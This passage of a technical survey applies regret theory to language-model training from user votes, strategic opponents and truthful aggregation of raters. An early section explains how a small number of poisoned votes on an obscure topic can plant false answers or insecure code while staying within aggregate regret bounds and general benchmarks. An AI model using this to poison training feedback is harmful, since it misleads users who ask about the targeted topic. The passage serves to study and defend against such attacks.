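Hillel and colleagues don't compare their results with regret bounds, so the following comparison is an inference that treats the model as if it were a learner in the repeated game. In the run with 100 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples, about 1% of the feedback is false and C is at most 100. By the 2C argument, the false feedback adds at most 200 units of regret, or 0.02 per round, which looks harmless.

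But the bound adds up losses over all prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns the attacker's topic, and so comes up about ten times in 10,100 rounds. If the model answers all of them falsely, its total loss rises by at most about 10, or 0.001 per round. The provider could stay well within the bound while everyone who asks about that topic gets a false answer.

A bound for that topic alone would not help. A separate learner for the topic would receive ten honest ratings and 100 false ones, so 2C would be far larger than the number of honest rounds. The provider should therefore compare C with the amount of honest feedback on the topic under attack, which may be close to zero for obscure subjects. Di and colleagues' bound has the same problem, because it also sums regret over all prompts.

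General benchmarks can miss the damage for the same reason. In the experiment with invented creatures, the attacked model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed around 60%, close to its score before training.

### Limits of the experiment, and defences

Several features of the experiment make the results hard to apply to commercial assistants. The models were small, and the researchers trained them on fixed batches of data instead of repeatedly updating a deployed product. They did induce GPT-5 to produce false statements about 43% of the time, but they didn't retrain it on votes. Commercial providers may also filter feedback in ways outsiders can't see. The multiple-choice tests exaggerate the practical effect, since users rarely ask a model to pick between a true statement and a planted one. The model was also unreliable on the financial news questions to begin with, with a starting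 rate of 34%. The insecure code results are less open to the objection about multiple-choice tests, because the flaw appeared when the model was simply asked to write a program.

Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing of user feedback and say they have contacted major providers, but they test no defences. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends corruption-robust learning to ranked lists, such as search results, with regret guarantees and experiments. These results don't show whether the approach would work for language models trained on votes.

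The theory gives some guidance on which defences to test. Collecting more honest votes on unrelated topics reduces the share of false votes without reducing C. Limiting how many votes each account can cast on a topic reduces C directly, although an attacker can open more accounts. Giving less weight to votes on unfamiliar comparisons, as Di and colleagues do, should protect obscure topics, but it would also slow the model's learning from honest users who correct its mistakes there. A provider could also check the topics that received the most new votes by comparing the model's answers before and after each update. A change is more likely to show up there than in an average over all prompts.

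## An opponent who plans around the learner's algorithm

An opponent can steer a learner without falsifying anything. Suppose a large customer supplies most of the provider's ratings, knows that the provider runs Hedge, and earns money when the provider shows a particular style. The customer rates every answer honestly but chooses when to send each kind of request, and so controls when each style does well. The corruption budget C is zero because the provider sees the true losses. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much such an opponent can gain.

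### A game with three options

In their example, the opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's. Higher payoffs are better, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is the most it can get per round by announcing a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, when the learner plays its best reply. Here the value is 0. If the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent gets −2. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets 0 when the learner plays Left, −2 when the learner plays Mid, and at most ½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0 when the learner plays Right.

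The opponent can do much better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The next table shows this plan for T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, against an idealised learner that always plays the column with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Opponent earns | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −5,000, 0 |
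| 5,001–5,050 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −4,950, 0 |
| 5,051–10,000 | Bottom | Right | 9,900 | −4,950, 0, 0 |

The opponent earns 9,900, which approaches 10,000 as ε shrinks. The learner gains 50 in the first 5,000 rounds, loses it in the next 50, and ends with 0. Playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned 0, so the learner's external regret is 0. But the learner played Right for 4,950 rounds, all while the opponent was playing Bottom, and Mid would have earned 1 in each of those rounds.

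Swap regret counts this missed gain. In terms of losses, it is

$$R_T^{\mathrm{swap}}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_t(i)\big[\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(\pi(i))\big],$$

where the rule π assigns each option a replacement, possibly itself. External regret is the special case in which π replaces every option with the same one. In the example, replacing Right with Mid and leaving Left alone gives a swap regret of 4,950. External regret misses it because playing Mid in every round would also have lost 5,000 in the first half.

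Hedge moves more gradually than the idealised learner, so ε has to be larger for Hedge to settle on Left. With ε = 0.1 and a learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds, the opponent earns about 7,850. Hedge's external regret is about 28, well within its bound of 148 for payoffs between −1 and 1, but its swap regret is about 4,050. With a million rounds and ε = 0.03, the opponent earns about 937,000. Deng and colleagues let ε shrink slowly as T grows, so the opponent earns T minus a term that grows more slowly than T.

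### Mean-based learners

The same plan works against all mean-based learners, a class that Mark Braverman and colleagues defined in 2018. Let σ(i) be the total reward that option i would have earned so far. A learner is γ-mean-based if it gives option i a probability of at most γ whenever σ(i) is more than γT below some other option's total. It is mean-based if γ can go to zero as T grows.

Hedge qualifies because its probabilities depend on the totals exponentially. If option i trails option j by more than γT, then

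$$p(i)\le\frac{p(i)}{p(j)}=e^{-\eta\,(\sigma(j)-\sigma(i))}<e^{-\eta\gamma T},$$

and with the usual η this is below γ once γ is of order (ln T)/√T. With ten styles and 10,000 rounds, γ is about 0.011. Any style that trails the leader by more than about 106 has a probability of about 1% or less.

Exp3 uses only estimated totals, so it must explore enough to keep the estimates accurate. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, prove that a version of Exp3 is mean-based if its share of random exploration in round t is of order (ln t/t)^(1/4), which is still about 17% at round 10,000. The constants in the proof are also large, and with ten options the guarantee is vacuous until about 12 million rounds. They also prove that no learner with bandit feedback can have γ below order 1/√t.

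A mean-based learner is easy to exploit because anyone who knows the N totals can predict its next choice, except when the leaders are nearly tied. The opponent can therefore choose its moves to steer the totals. In the example, the rounds of Top put Mid 5,000 points behind. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the learner's best reply, but it needs 5,000 rounds to catch up, and the game ends just as it does. Right, whose total never changes, leads for nearly all of those rounds.

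Deng and colleagues reduce the general problem to finding the best path through the space of totals. The space has N regions, one for each option that could be in the lead, and the opponent's income at any moment depends on its action and the region the path is in. They leave open how to compute the best path and whether a computer can always find it.

The same inertia hurts Hedge when preferences drift, but here the opponent times the change. Restarting Hedge on a fixed schedule doesn't solve the problem. If the provider restarts it every 1,000 rounds, an opponent who knows the schedule can play Top and then Bottom within each block. With ε = 0.17, the opponent still earns about 5,900 over 10,000 rounds.

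### Where planning gains nothing

Against any learner with sublinear external regret, the opponent can earn close to its Stackelberg value per round by playing the fixed strategy it would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best reply. For this result, Deng and colleagues assume that no option of the learner's can be replaced by a mix of its other options that does at least as well whatever the opponent plays. They also identify three situations in which planning can raise the opponent's total payoff above the Stackelberg level by at most a sublinear amount.

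In a constant-sum game, the learner loses whatever the opponent gains. Low external regret guarantees the learner nearly as much as its best fixed reply to the opponent's overall mix of actions would earn, so the opponent gets at most the remainder. A saboteur who only wants the provider's losses to be high faces the same limit. In the three-column game, by contrast, the opponent gains 2 per round in the second half, while the learner does no worse than if it had played Right throughout.

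A learner with only two options is also safe. Switching to the other option in every round would gain exactly the sum of what "always play the first" and "always play the second" would gain. If both of those gains are small, so is the learner's swap regret.

The third situation is any game of this kind in which the learner has sublinear swap regret. Low swap regret means that each option b the learner plays is nearly a best reply to the opponent's mix of actions in the rounds where b was played. The opponent could therefore have earned about the same per round in those rounds by announcing that mix, which by definition earns no more than the Stackelberg value. Since this holds for every b, the opponent's average payoff over the whole game is at most about the Stackelberg value.

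In the three-column example, this argument limits the opponent's total payoff to at most twice the learner's swap regret. When the learner plays Right, the opponent gains 2 in each round of Bottom and loses 2 in each round of Top. Switching from Right to Mid would gain the learner 1 in each of those Bottom rounds and lose it 1 in each of those Top rounds. The other columns never give the opponent a positive payoff. For Hedge, the limit is about 8,100, close to the 7,850 that the opponent earns.

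In other games, the opponent can gain much more from the same amount of swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives an example with two options, one of which gives the opponent 1 and the learner slightly less than the other would. Suppose the learner loses 0.01 each time it picks that option, and picks it in half of 10,000 rounds. The learner's regret is 50, but the opponent gains 5,000, although its Stackelberg value is 0. Hedge's regret bound for two options is 59, which doesn't rule this out. The opponent's average gain eventually goes to zero, but this may take a very long time. According to the review, games with private information, or with several moves in each round, need stronger conditions than low swap regret.

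### Building a learner with low swap regret

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The learner runs N copies of the algorithm, one for each option. In each round:

1. Copy i recommends a distribution $q_i$ over the options. These distributions form the rows of a matrix Q.
2. The learner finds a distribution p that satisfies p = pQ and draws its option from p.
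3. Copy i receives the losses multiplied by p(i), so it learns mostly from rounds in which the learner was likely to play option i.

When p = pQ, drawing an option directly from p is equivalent to drawing a copy from p and following that copy's recommendation. Such a p always exists because it is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain with transition matrix Q.

For the proof, let R be the bound on each copy's external regret. Copy i does nearly as well as any single option on its own losses, including the replacement π(i):

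$$\sum_t p_t(i)\,\langle q_{t,i},\ell_t\rangle\;\le\;\sum_t p_t(i)\,\ell_t(\pi(i))+R.$$

We sum over the N copies. By step 2, the left side becomes the learner's actual total loss, and the right side becomes its loss under the replacement rule plus NR. The swap regret is therefore at most NR.

In the three-column game, the learner seldom plays Right during the first half, so the copy for Right receives little data. When the learner moves to Right after the switch, that copy starts receiving new payoffs, and Mid soon looks better. With three copies of Hedge, the swap regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 445, so the opponent can earn at most about 890.

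The protection makes the regret bound grow faster with the number of options. With ten styles, NR is ten times Hedge's bound of 107, or about 1,070. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that using copies with optimal regret for an unknown T improves the order from N√(T ln N) to √(NT ln N). The improved bound, 2√(NT ln N), is about 960 for ten styles, so the gain is small for a short list. With 1,000 styles, both bounds exceed 10,000 and guarantee nothing. The learner also has to maintain N² weights and solve for p in every round. The construction also works with bandit feedback when combined with loss estimates like Exp3's.

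### Opponents who react, and policy regret

The opponent who plays Top and then Bottom is an oblivious adversary, because it uses its knowledge of the algorithm to fix the whole schedule beforehand. Policy regret is meant for adaptive adversaries, which react to the learner's actual choices.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round t as a function $f_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$ of all the learner's choices so far. With $I_t$ as the learner's actual choice in round t, policy regret is

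$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)\Big]-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(i,\dots,i).$$

The second term is the loss the learner would have had by playing option i from the start, with the adversary reacting to those choices. External regret leaves out this reaction, so the two measures are equal when the adversary is oblivious.

Suppose users who get a friendly answer in the first round decide the assistant is a toy and remain dissatisfied with every later answer. If the first answer is brief or detailed, they are satisfied from then on. A provider that chooses its first style at random, with equal odds for all three, has an expected loss of about 3,333 over 10,000 rounds. Its external regret is 0, because in every round all three styles would have had the same loss. Its policy regret is about 3,333, because giving brief answers from the start would have led to no loss.

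Arora and colleagues use this construction to prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Any learner gives at least one of the N options a probability of at least 1/N in the first round, and an adversary who knows the algorithm can make that option the fatal one. The policy regret is then at least (T − 1)/N. Neither randomising nor learning can avoid this, because only the first choice matters and the learner makes it before receiving any feedback.

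Their paper also has an example aimed at Exp3, in which the adversary computes Exp3's current probabilities and gives each option a loss equal to its probability. Exp3's distribution converges to equal probabilities, so with ten styles Exp3 loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely. A learner that stuck to any one style would have sublinear total loss.

A learner can even achieve low external regret by raising the losses of the alternatives. Suppose an adversary responds to one particular action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that always plays that action loses 1 in nearly every round, but so does every action it is compared with.

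### Batching against short memories

Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the adversary has bounded memory. An adversary has memory m if each loss depends on the learner's current choice and the m choices before it, but not on earlier ones. For example, an adversary that adds a fixed penalty whenever the learner switches options has memory 1.

Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into batches of τ > m rounds. The learner asks an ordinary algorithm for one option, plays it for the whole batch, and reports only the average loss back to the algorithm. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary can remember only the current option, so the losses are what they would have been if the learner had always played it. Each batch therefore adds at most m to the difference between external and policy regret. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret is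 at most

$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

Longer batches shrink the second term but give the algorithm fewer updates. If R(J) is of order √J, the first term is of order √(Tτ), the best τ is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order T^(2/3). In general, regret of order J^q becomes policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)).

With Exp3, ten styles, 10,000 rounds and m = 1, the policy regret bound is lowest, at about 3,150, when each batch lasts nine or ten rounds. Exp3's ordinary regret bound is 679. If the adversary remembers ten choices, the policy regret bound is about 6,800. The provider can set τ without knowing m, as long as τ turns out to be larger than m.

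Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove that the T^(2/3) rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors, even with full information and m = 1. In each round, their adversary imposes the loss of the option the learner chose in the previous round, plus a penalty for switching. Seeing the loss of every current option then doesn't help much, because the learner finds out how good its previous option was but not how good the others would have been. With a switching cost but no such delay, full information allows regret of order √T, while bandit feedback still leads to T^(2/3).

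### Whether manipulability is a defect

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a review from January 2026, calls an algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can earn more per round than its Stackelberg value, by an amount that doesn't vanish as the number of rounds grows. Mean-based learners with low regret are manipulable, while learners with low swap regret aren't. The review presents this as a difference in robustness, but its definition is based on the opponent's earnings, not on whether the learner is worse off.

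Durmann and Kleber (June 2026) object that exploitation need not imply regret. They show that a mean-based learner's external regret is sublinear in the three-column game. Braverman and colleagues had already noted the same about their auction example. Durmann and Kleber conclude that such algorithms are "predictable" rather than necessarily exploitable, and that predictability may help a learner, as a public commitment sometimes does.

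This answers the objection about external regret, but Durmann and Kleber concede that mean-based algorithms seem to suffer swap regret. Being mean-based doesn't guarantee low external regret either. They construct a mean-based learner that has linear regret because it picks the worse option whenever two totals are nearly equal. Conversely, a learner with low external regret can still be seriously harmed. In the auction, the seller attracts the learning bidder with low prices, then raises them while the bidder's totals still favour high bids. The seller ends up with the entire value of the sales, leaving the bidder with nothing.

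*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares algorithms by how well the learner does when the opponent plans against each one. External and swap regret do not account for how the opponent's plan would change with the algorithm. In the paper's setting, the learner commits to an algorithm without knowing the opponent's payoffs, and the opponent then plays whatever sequence is best for itself. One algorithm dominates another if, up to differences sublinear in T, the learner does at least as well with it against every possible opponent, and does better by an amount linear in T against at least one.

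For the three-column game with ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the measures give very different figures:

| Measure | What it compares | Result for Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulability | The opponent's total with its total at the Stackelberg value | 7,850 against 0 |
| External regret | The learner's total with the best fixed option's, given the same moves by the opponent | 28 |
| Swap regret | The learner's total with its total under the best replacement rule, given the same moves | 4,050 |
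| Policy regret | The learner's total with the best fixed option's, allowing for the opponent's reactions | 28, since the schedule is fixed |
| Comparison of algorithms | The learner's total with what another algorithm would earn once the opponent adjusts its plan | At most about 1,000 worse than a learner with low swap regret |

The last row follows from the opponent's options. Against a learner with low swap regret, the opponent can earn only about 0, either by playing Top throughout, which leaves the learner with about 1,000, or by mixing Top and Bottom equally, which leaves the learner with about 0. A learner using Hedge ends with −28. The swap regret of 4,050 is therefore much larger than the learner's gain from switching to a better algorithm, because the opponent would then no longer play Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

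Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that Hedge and similar algorithms are dominated in large classes of games, while algorithms with low swap regret are never dominated. Their proof represents each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run combinations of the two players' actions that an opponent can bring about. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every algorithm with low external regret contains it. Hedge's menu can be larger. In the three-column game, it includes Top with Left in half the rounds and Bottom with Right in nearly all the rest.

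The additional combinations can also help the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that in some contract games, where one party pays another according to results, both sides earn more when the learner runs a manipulable algorithm and the opponent exploits it. Even when another algorithm dominates Hedge, that algorithm often doesn't have low swap regret.

A provider that knows what a large customer wants may therefore do better with an algorithm that the customer can manipulate. If it doesn't know, low swap regret is the safer choice, provided its list of styles is short enough for the bound to be informative. Neither choice protects the provider when users react permanently to early answers, as in the fatal first answer example.

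## Raters who misreport to gain influence

A corruption budget counts false ratings regardless of the raters' motives. If the provider knows what its raters want, it can look for a rule under which they gain nothing by lying.

Suppose the options are now N raters instead of N styles. In each round, the provider has two candidate answers, and rater i reports a probability $q_t(i)$ that users will prefer the first. The provider combines the reports, giving rater i a share $p_t(i)$ of the weight. Later it learns which answer users preferred, scores each report with a loss, and shifts weight towards raters with low losses. Each rater has a private belief, which may differ from the report. Some raters want more weight because it brings status or pay, while others want the assistant to match their own taste.

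### Why the scoring rule matters

Take a rater who believes there is a 70% chance that users will prefer the first answer.

| Report | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a rater believes an event has probability b and reports q, the expected absolute loss is b + q(1 − 2b). This is linear in q, so the rater does best by claiming to be certain, reporting either 0 or 1, unless b is ½. The expected squared loss is b(1 − b) + (q − b)², which is lowest at q = b. Squared loss is therefore proper, meaning that telling the truth minimises its expected value.

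*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies raters who want as much weight as possible. It considers rules that multiply a rater's weight by a factor depending only on that rater's report and the outcome. Such a rule is truthful if and only if the factor is a proper scoring rule, and this remains true when raters collude to maximise their combined weight. With squared loss, the factor 1 − ηℓ is therefore truthful. Hedge's factor $e^{-\eta\ell}$ is not quite truthful, since at η = 0.043 a rater who believes the probability is 70% does best by reporting about 70.4%.

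### When the provider counts mistakes

The provider may care about absolute loss rather than squared loss. If it has to serve one of the two answers, it wants to pick the wrong one as rarely as possible, and absolute loss measures that. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that the polling site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss.

Suppose the provider updates weights using absolute loss and serves the answer with more weight. One rater always reports 0 and another always 1. Because the rule is deterministic, an adversary can again make the provider wrong in all T rounds, while the better rater has a reported loss of at most T/2. But a rater who reports 1 may think 1 is only 51% likely. If the raters only slightly favoured their reports when they were wrong, and were certain when they were right, the better rater's true loss is about T/4. The provider has then lost about four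 times as much as it would have by following that rater's actual beliefs.

The table gives the provider's worst-case total loss over a long run, as a multiple of the best rater's true loss.

| Provider's rule | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, honest raters | 2 |
| Deterministic, standard update with absolute loss, selfish raters | At least 4 |
| Deterministic, truthful update (spherical score) | Between 2.2 and 3.41 |
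| Randomised, honest raters | 1 |
| Randomised, truthful update (Brier score, a form of squared loss) | At most 2.62 |

A truthful update helps, but Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no truthful rule of this kind can match the multiples for honest raters, because the two losses treat raters differently. A rater who always says 50% and a rater who is always certain but alternately right and wrong have the same average absolute loss of ½. A strictly proper score has to favour the first, because otherwise raters who really believed 50% would have no reason to say so. The first rater therefore builds up extra weight. If that rater then becomes certain and is wrong in every round, the provider keeps trusting the reports for a long time. In their construction for the Brier score, this last phase takes up a ninth of the rounds, and even a randomised provider has a regret of at least T/18, or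 about 556 over 10,000 rounds.

The same limit applies to rules under which raters may lie, given mild conditions on how their reports depend on their beliefs. The usual argument that a truthful rule can imitate any other rule fails here, because a report affects both the rater's weight and the provider's decision.

These are worst cases. In a simulation with ten raters who drifted between good and bad spells, the standard update lost 15–20% more than the best rater, while the truthful updates were within 5% of the best rater's loss after 2,000 rounds.

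### Why a proper loss is not enough for shares

Those results assume that raters care about their raw weights, but doubling everyone's weight would give nobody more influence. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that raters want a larger share of the total weight. A rater's share also depends on the other raters' losses.

Adapting their example, suppose ten raters start with equal weight, and the provider multiplies each weight by 1 − ηℓ, with squared loss and η = 0.5. Nine raters report 0, and the tenth believes the probability is 50%. If the event happens, the other nine lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the tenth rater keeps is a larger share of the total. The tenth rater can therefore increase its expected share by reporting more than 50%, which reduces its loss if the event happens and increases it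 otherwise.

| The tenth rater's report | Share if the event happens | Share if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.28% | 8.86% | 12.57% |
| 62% | 17.09% | 8.24% | 12.66% |

The gain is small, and with η = 0.1 the best report is only about 52%. But truthful reporting is no longer optimal, even though squared loss is proper.

### The weighted-score update

Freeman and colleagues fix this with a rule borrowed from wagering, in which people bet on the quality of their own forecasts. In each round, every rater stakes a fraction η of their share, and the pool goes disproportionately to those with below-average losses. The weighted-score update (WSU) is

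$$p_{t+1}(i)=p_t(i)\Big[1-\eta\Big(\ell_t(i)-\sum_j p_t(j)\,\ell_t(j)\Big)\Big].$$

The rule compares each loss with the weighted average loss, so the changes cancel and the shares still add up to 1 without being divided by their total.

To see why it is truthful, collect the terms that contain rater i's own loss. They are

$$-\eta\,p_t(i)\,\big(1-p_t(i)\big)\,\ell_t(i),$$

and the multiplier in front of the loss is fixed before the rater reports. The other raters' losses are simply added on. The rater can't influence those terms, so the only way to raise the expected share is to lower the expected loss, and with a proper loss that means telling the truth. In the example above, reporting 50% now gives an average share of 11.13%, compared with 11.06% for reporting 62%.

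The regret proof is shorter than Hedge's. Write $D_t$ for the best rater's loss minus the weighted average loss in round t. That rater's final share can't exceed 1, so

$$1\;\ge\;\frac1N\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta D_t).$$

Take logarithms and use ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x², which holds for x ≤ ½. The sum of the $D_t$ is minus the regret, and each $D_t^2$ is at most 1, which leaves

$$R_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\eta T,\qquad\text{or }2\sqrt{T\ln N}\text{ at }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}.$$

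For ten raters and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 303, compared with 107 for Hedge. Because raters report their beliefs, the bound applies to regret on their true losses as well as on their reported ones.

If raters report honestly and the loss is squared, a version of Hedge that averages their reports has much lower regret, of order ln N, which doesn't grow with T. Freeman and colleagues left open whether any truthful rule can match this.

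If the provider can consult only one rater per round, it must estimate losses, as Exp3 does. The bandit version of WSU adds some random exploration, and its regret bound is 2(4T)^(2/3)(N ln N)^(1/3), which is about 6,650 in the example, compared with 679 for Exp3. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that no choice of learning rate and exploration can bring this algorithm's worst-case regret below order T^(2/3). *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) also discusses this lower bound, which does not apply to truthful bandit algorithms in general.

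Freeman and colleagues tested their rules on forecasts of American football games that members of the public had submitted to FiveThirtyEight, with 267 games per season. WSU did about as well as the ordinary multiplicative update but worse than Hedge, and the bandit version did only slightly worse than Exp3. The tests suggest that truthful rules lose little accuracy, but they don't show that WSU makes forecasters more honest, because every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts.

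### Raters who plan ahead

Under WSU, a rater who cares only about the next round does best by reporting truthfully. A rater who plans further ahead can gain by lying, because the multiplier p(1 − p) in a later round depends on the share the rater has by then.

In an example from Freeman and colleagues, two raters start with equal shares. The first believes the probability is 70% in round 1 and 60% in round 2, and the second reports 40% and then 0%. The first rater expects to beat the second in round 2 and would gain most from doing so if their shares were still equal, so it wants the shares to change little in round 1. Reporting slightly less than 70%, closer to the second rater's 40%, reduces that change. At η = 0.5, the best report is about 69.4%, which raises the first rater's expected share after two rounds by about 0.000004. That gain is too small to be worth misreporting for, but Freeman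 and colleagues could not rule out larger gains in other cases.

Their second algorithm, ELF-X, removes this incentive completely. It holds a lottery for each past round, which rater i wins with probability

$$\frac1N\Big(1-\ell_t(i)+\frac1N\sum_j\ell_t(j)\Big),$$

and the provider follows whoever has won the most lotteries. A report affects only its own round's lottery, and the truth gives the best chance of winning it, so planning ahead doesn't help. An earlier version of the lottery has linear regret in the worst case, since with two raters who always report 0 or 1 it becomes follow-the-leader. ELF-X adds randomness to avoid this. Freeman and colleagues had no regret bound for it, and in their tests on football forecasts it did worse than WSU, especially with many raters. In 2021, Rafael Frongillo and colleagues proved a sublinear regret bound for forecasters who plan ahead, using algorithms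 that are approximately truthful.

### Reweighting the people who label a model's answers

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply these ideas to RLHF. Their game has N labelers and T rounds, each perhaps a week long:

1. The provider samples a batch of prompts and two answers to each. Every labeler reports a probability that the first answer is better.
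2. The provider takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on the result with DPO.
3. It deploys the model, observes which answer customers really preferred for each prompt, and multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 − α times that labeler's average squared error.

Hao and Duan assume that each labeler wants to maximize the sum of its weights over all T rounds. They prove that truthful reporting is then a labeler's best strategy and that regret, measured by squared error against the best labeler, is at most 3√(T ln N/2).

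They also claim that current practice, which weights all labelers equally, has linear regret. Their proof uses a case where one labeler is always right and the others are wrong enough to outvote that person in every round. If nine out of ten labelers are certain and wrong, the average has a squared error of 0.81 per prompt. This case involves no strategic behaviour, and it doesn't show that averaging usually does badly. When raters make different mistakes, their average can be better than any one of them. In simulations by Freeman and colleagues with 50 forecasters whose beliefs varied at random, weighted averages had negative regret throughout.

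Hao and Duan's truthfulness result assumes that labelers care about their raw weights, although the provider's average uses only their shares of the total weight. With one prompt per round, the update is the same one that Freeman and colleagues showed can be manipulated to gain a larger share. WSU would fix this for labelers who look only one round ahead.

The regret bound also guarantees little with one round per week. With ten labelers, it is about 0.32 per round after two years. A provider that ignored its labelers and always predicted 50% would have a squared error of 0.25, so its regret could not exceed 0.25 per round. Hao and Duan's bound falls below that level after about 166 weeks.

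The evidence is a simulation in which both the labelers' preferences and the customers' choices are random numbers. Weight moved to the more accurate labelers, and regret per round fell towards zero, as the theorem predicts. The simulation did not test whether real people would lie. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) sets up nearly the same game for crowdworkers, who want either influence or payment.

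### Raters who care about the outcome

A rater may care more about how the assistant behaves than about how much weight their feedback gets. Suppose six raters rank brief answers first, detailed second and friendly third, while four rank detailed first, brief second and friendly third. A reward model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons ranks the styles by Borda score, the share of its comparisons that a style wins, which is 0.8 for brief and 0.7 for detailed. If the four pretend to like brief answers least, brief's score falls to 0.6 and detailed wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this incentive and concludes that collecting feedback is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people who may lie.

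*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses labelers who misreport to gain influence in a single round of training. Each labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and the provider wants the policy with the highest average reward across labelers. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting.

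Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences fail this test, and under one of them a single liar can do almost unlimited damage. In the paper's example, one labeler disagrees with all the others and claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody actually cares about. This shifts the policy so much that the average reward falls close to zero.

Strategyproof methods have a different problem, which is that their average reward can be low. A theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two alternatives. The same holds for training on preferences. Suppose the provider always follows one of ten raters, who values friendly answers at 1 and brief ones at 0.99. The other nine value brief answers at 1 and friendly ones at 0. Brief answers would give an average reward of 0.999,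 but the provider serves friendly ones, which give 0.1. With N raters, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/N of the best possible average, however much data it has.

To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and settle for approximate truthfulness. The assumption is roughly that the provider can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

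1. Fit a separate reward function to each labeler's comparisons by maximum likelihood, and find the range of feature weights that fit about as well.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

A median is hard to manipulate. If five labelers give brevity weights of −2, 0, 1, 3 and 5, the mean is 1.4 and the median is 1. If the last labeler claims 15 instead of 5, the mean rises to 3.4 but the median stays at 1.

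With d features and n comparisons per labeler, a labeler can gain at most order √(d/n) by lying, provided the comparisons cover every policy that a lie might bring about. The policy's average reward falls short of the best by at most order

$$\sqrt{d/N}+N\sqrt{d/n}.$$

To halve both terms, the provider needs four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each. The first term also relies on the median approaching the mean as N grows, which doesn't happen when tastes are lopsided. If 60% of labelers slightly prefer brief answers and 40% badly need detailed ones, the median reflects the 60%'s slight preference no matter how many labelers there are. The main paper contains theorems but no experiments.

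Hao and Duan reach the opposite verdict on medians, because their labelers want their own reports to count. The median discourages lying by people who want a particular outcome. But if the provider gives weight only to the median report, a labeler who wants weight has to guess where the median will be, and the labelers may all settle on the same arbitrary number.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) leaves out preference estimation and examines which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof. It looks closely at random dictatorship, which picks a labeler at random and follows that person. Under that rule, the single liar above would gain nothing by exaggerating, because a report counts only if the provider picks the labeler who gave it, and the provider then follows it completely, however strongly the labeler claims to feel.

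### When nobody can check the answer

The weight-based methods all assume that the provider eventually learns who was right. This is reasonable for forecasts. A football game, for example, has a result within days, and all the forecasters are judged against that result. The assumption is nearly as reasonable for code, because the provider can run the code, although tests check only the behaviour they cover.

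Scoring labelers against customers' choices between two answers is less straightforward, because it rewards labelers for predicting customers, not for stating their own views. If a labeler prefers the detailed answer but expects only 30% of customers to choose it, the best report under squared loss is 30%. Hao and Duan's model avoids this conflict by assuming that each labeler believes customers' choices follow the labeler's own preference. A report of 30% is right if the provider wants to forecast demand. But if the provider hired labelers because customers might choose flattery over accuracy, the rule trains labelers to stop objecting to flattery.

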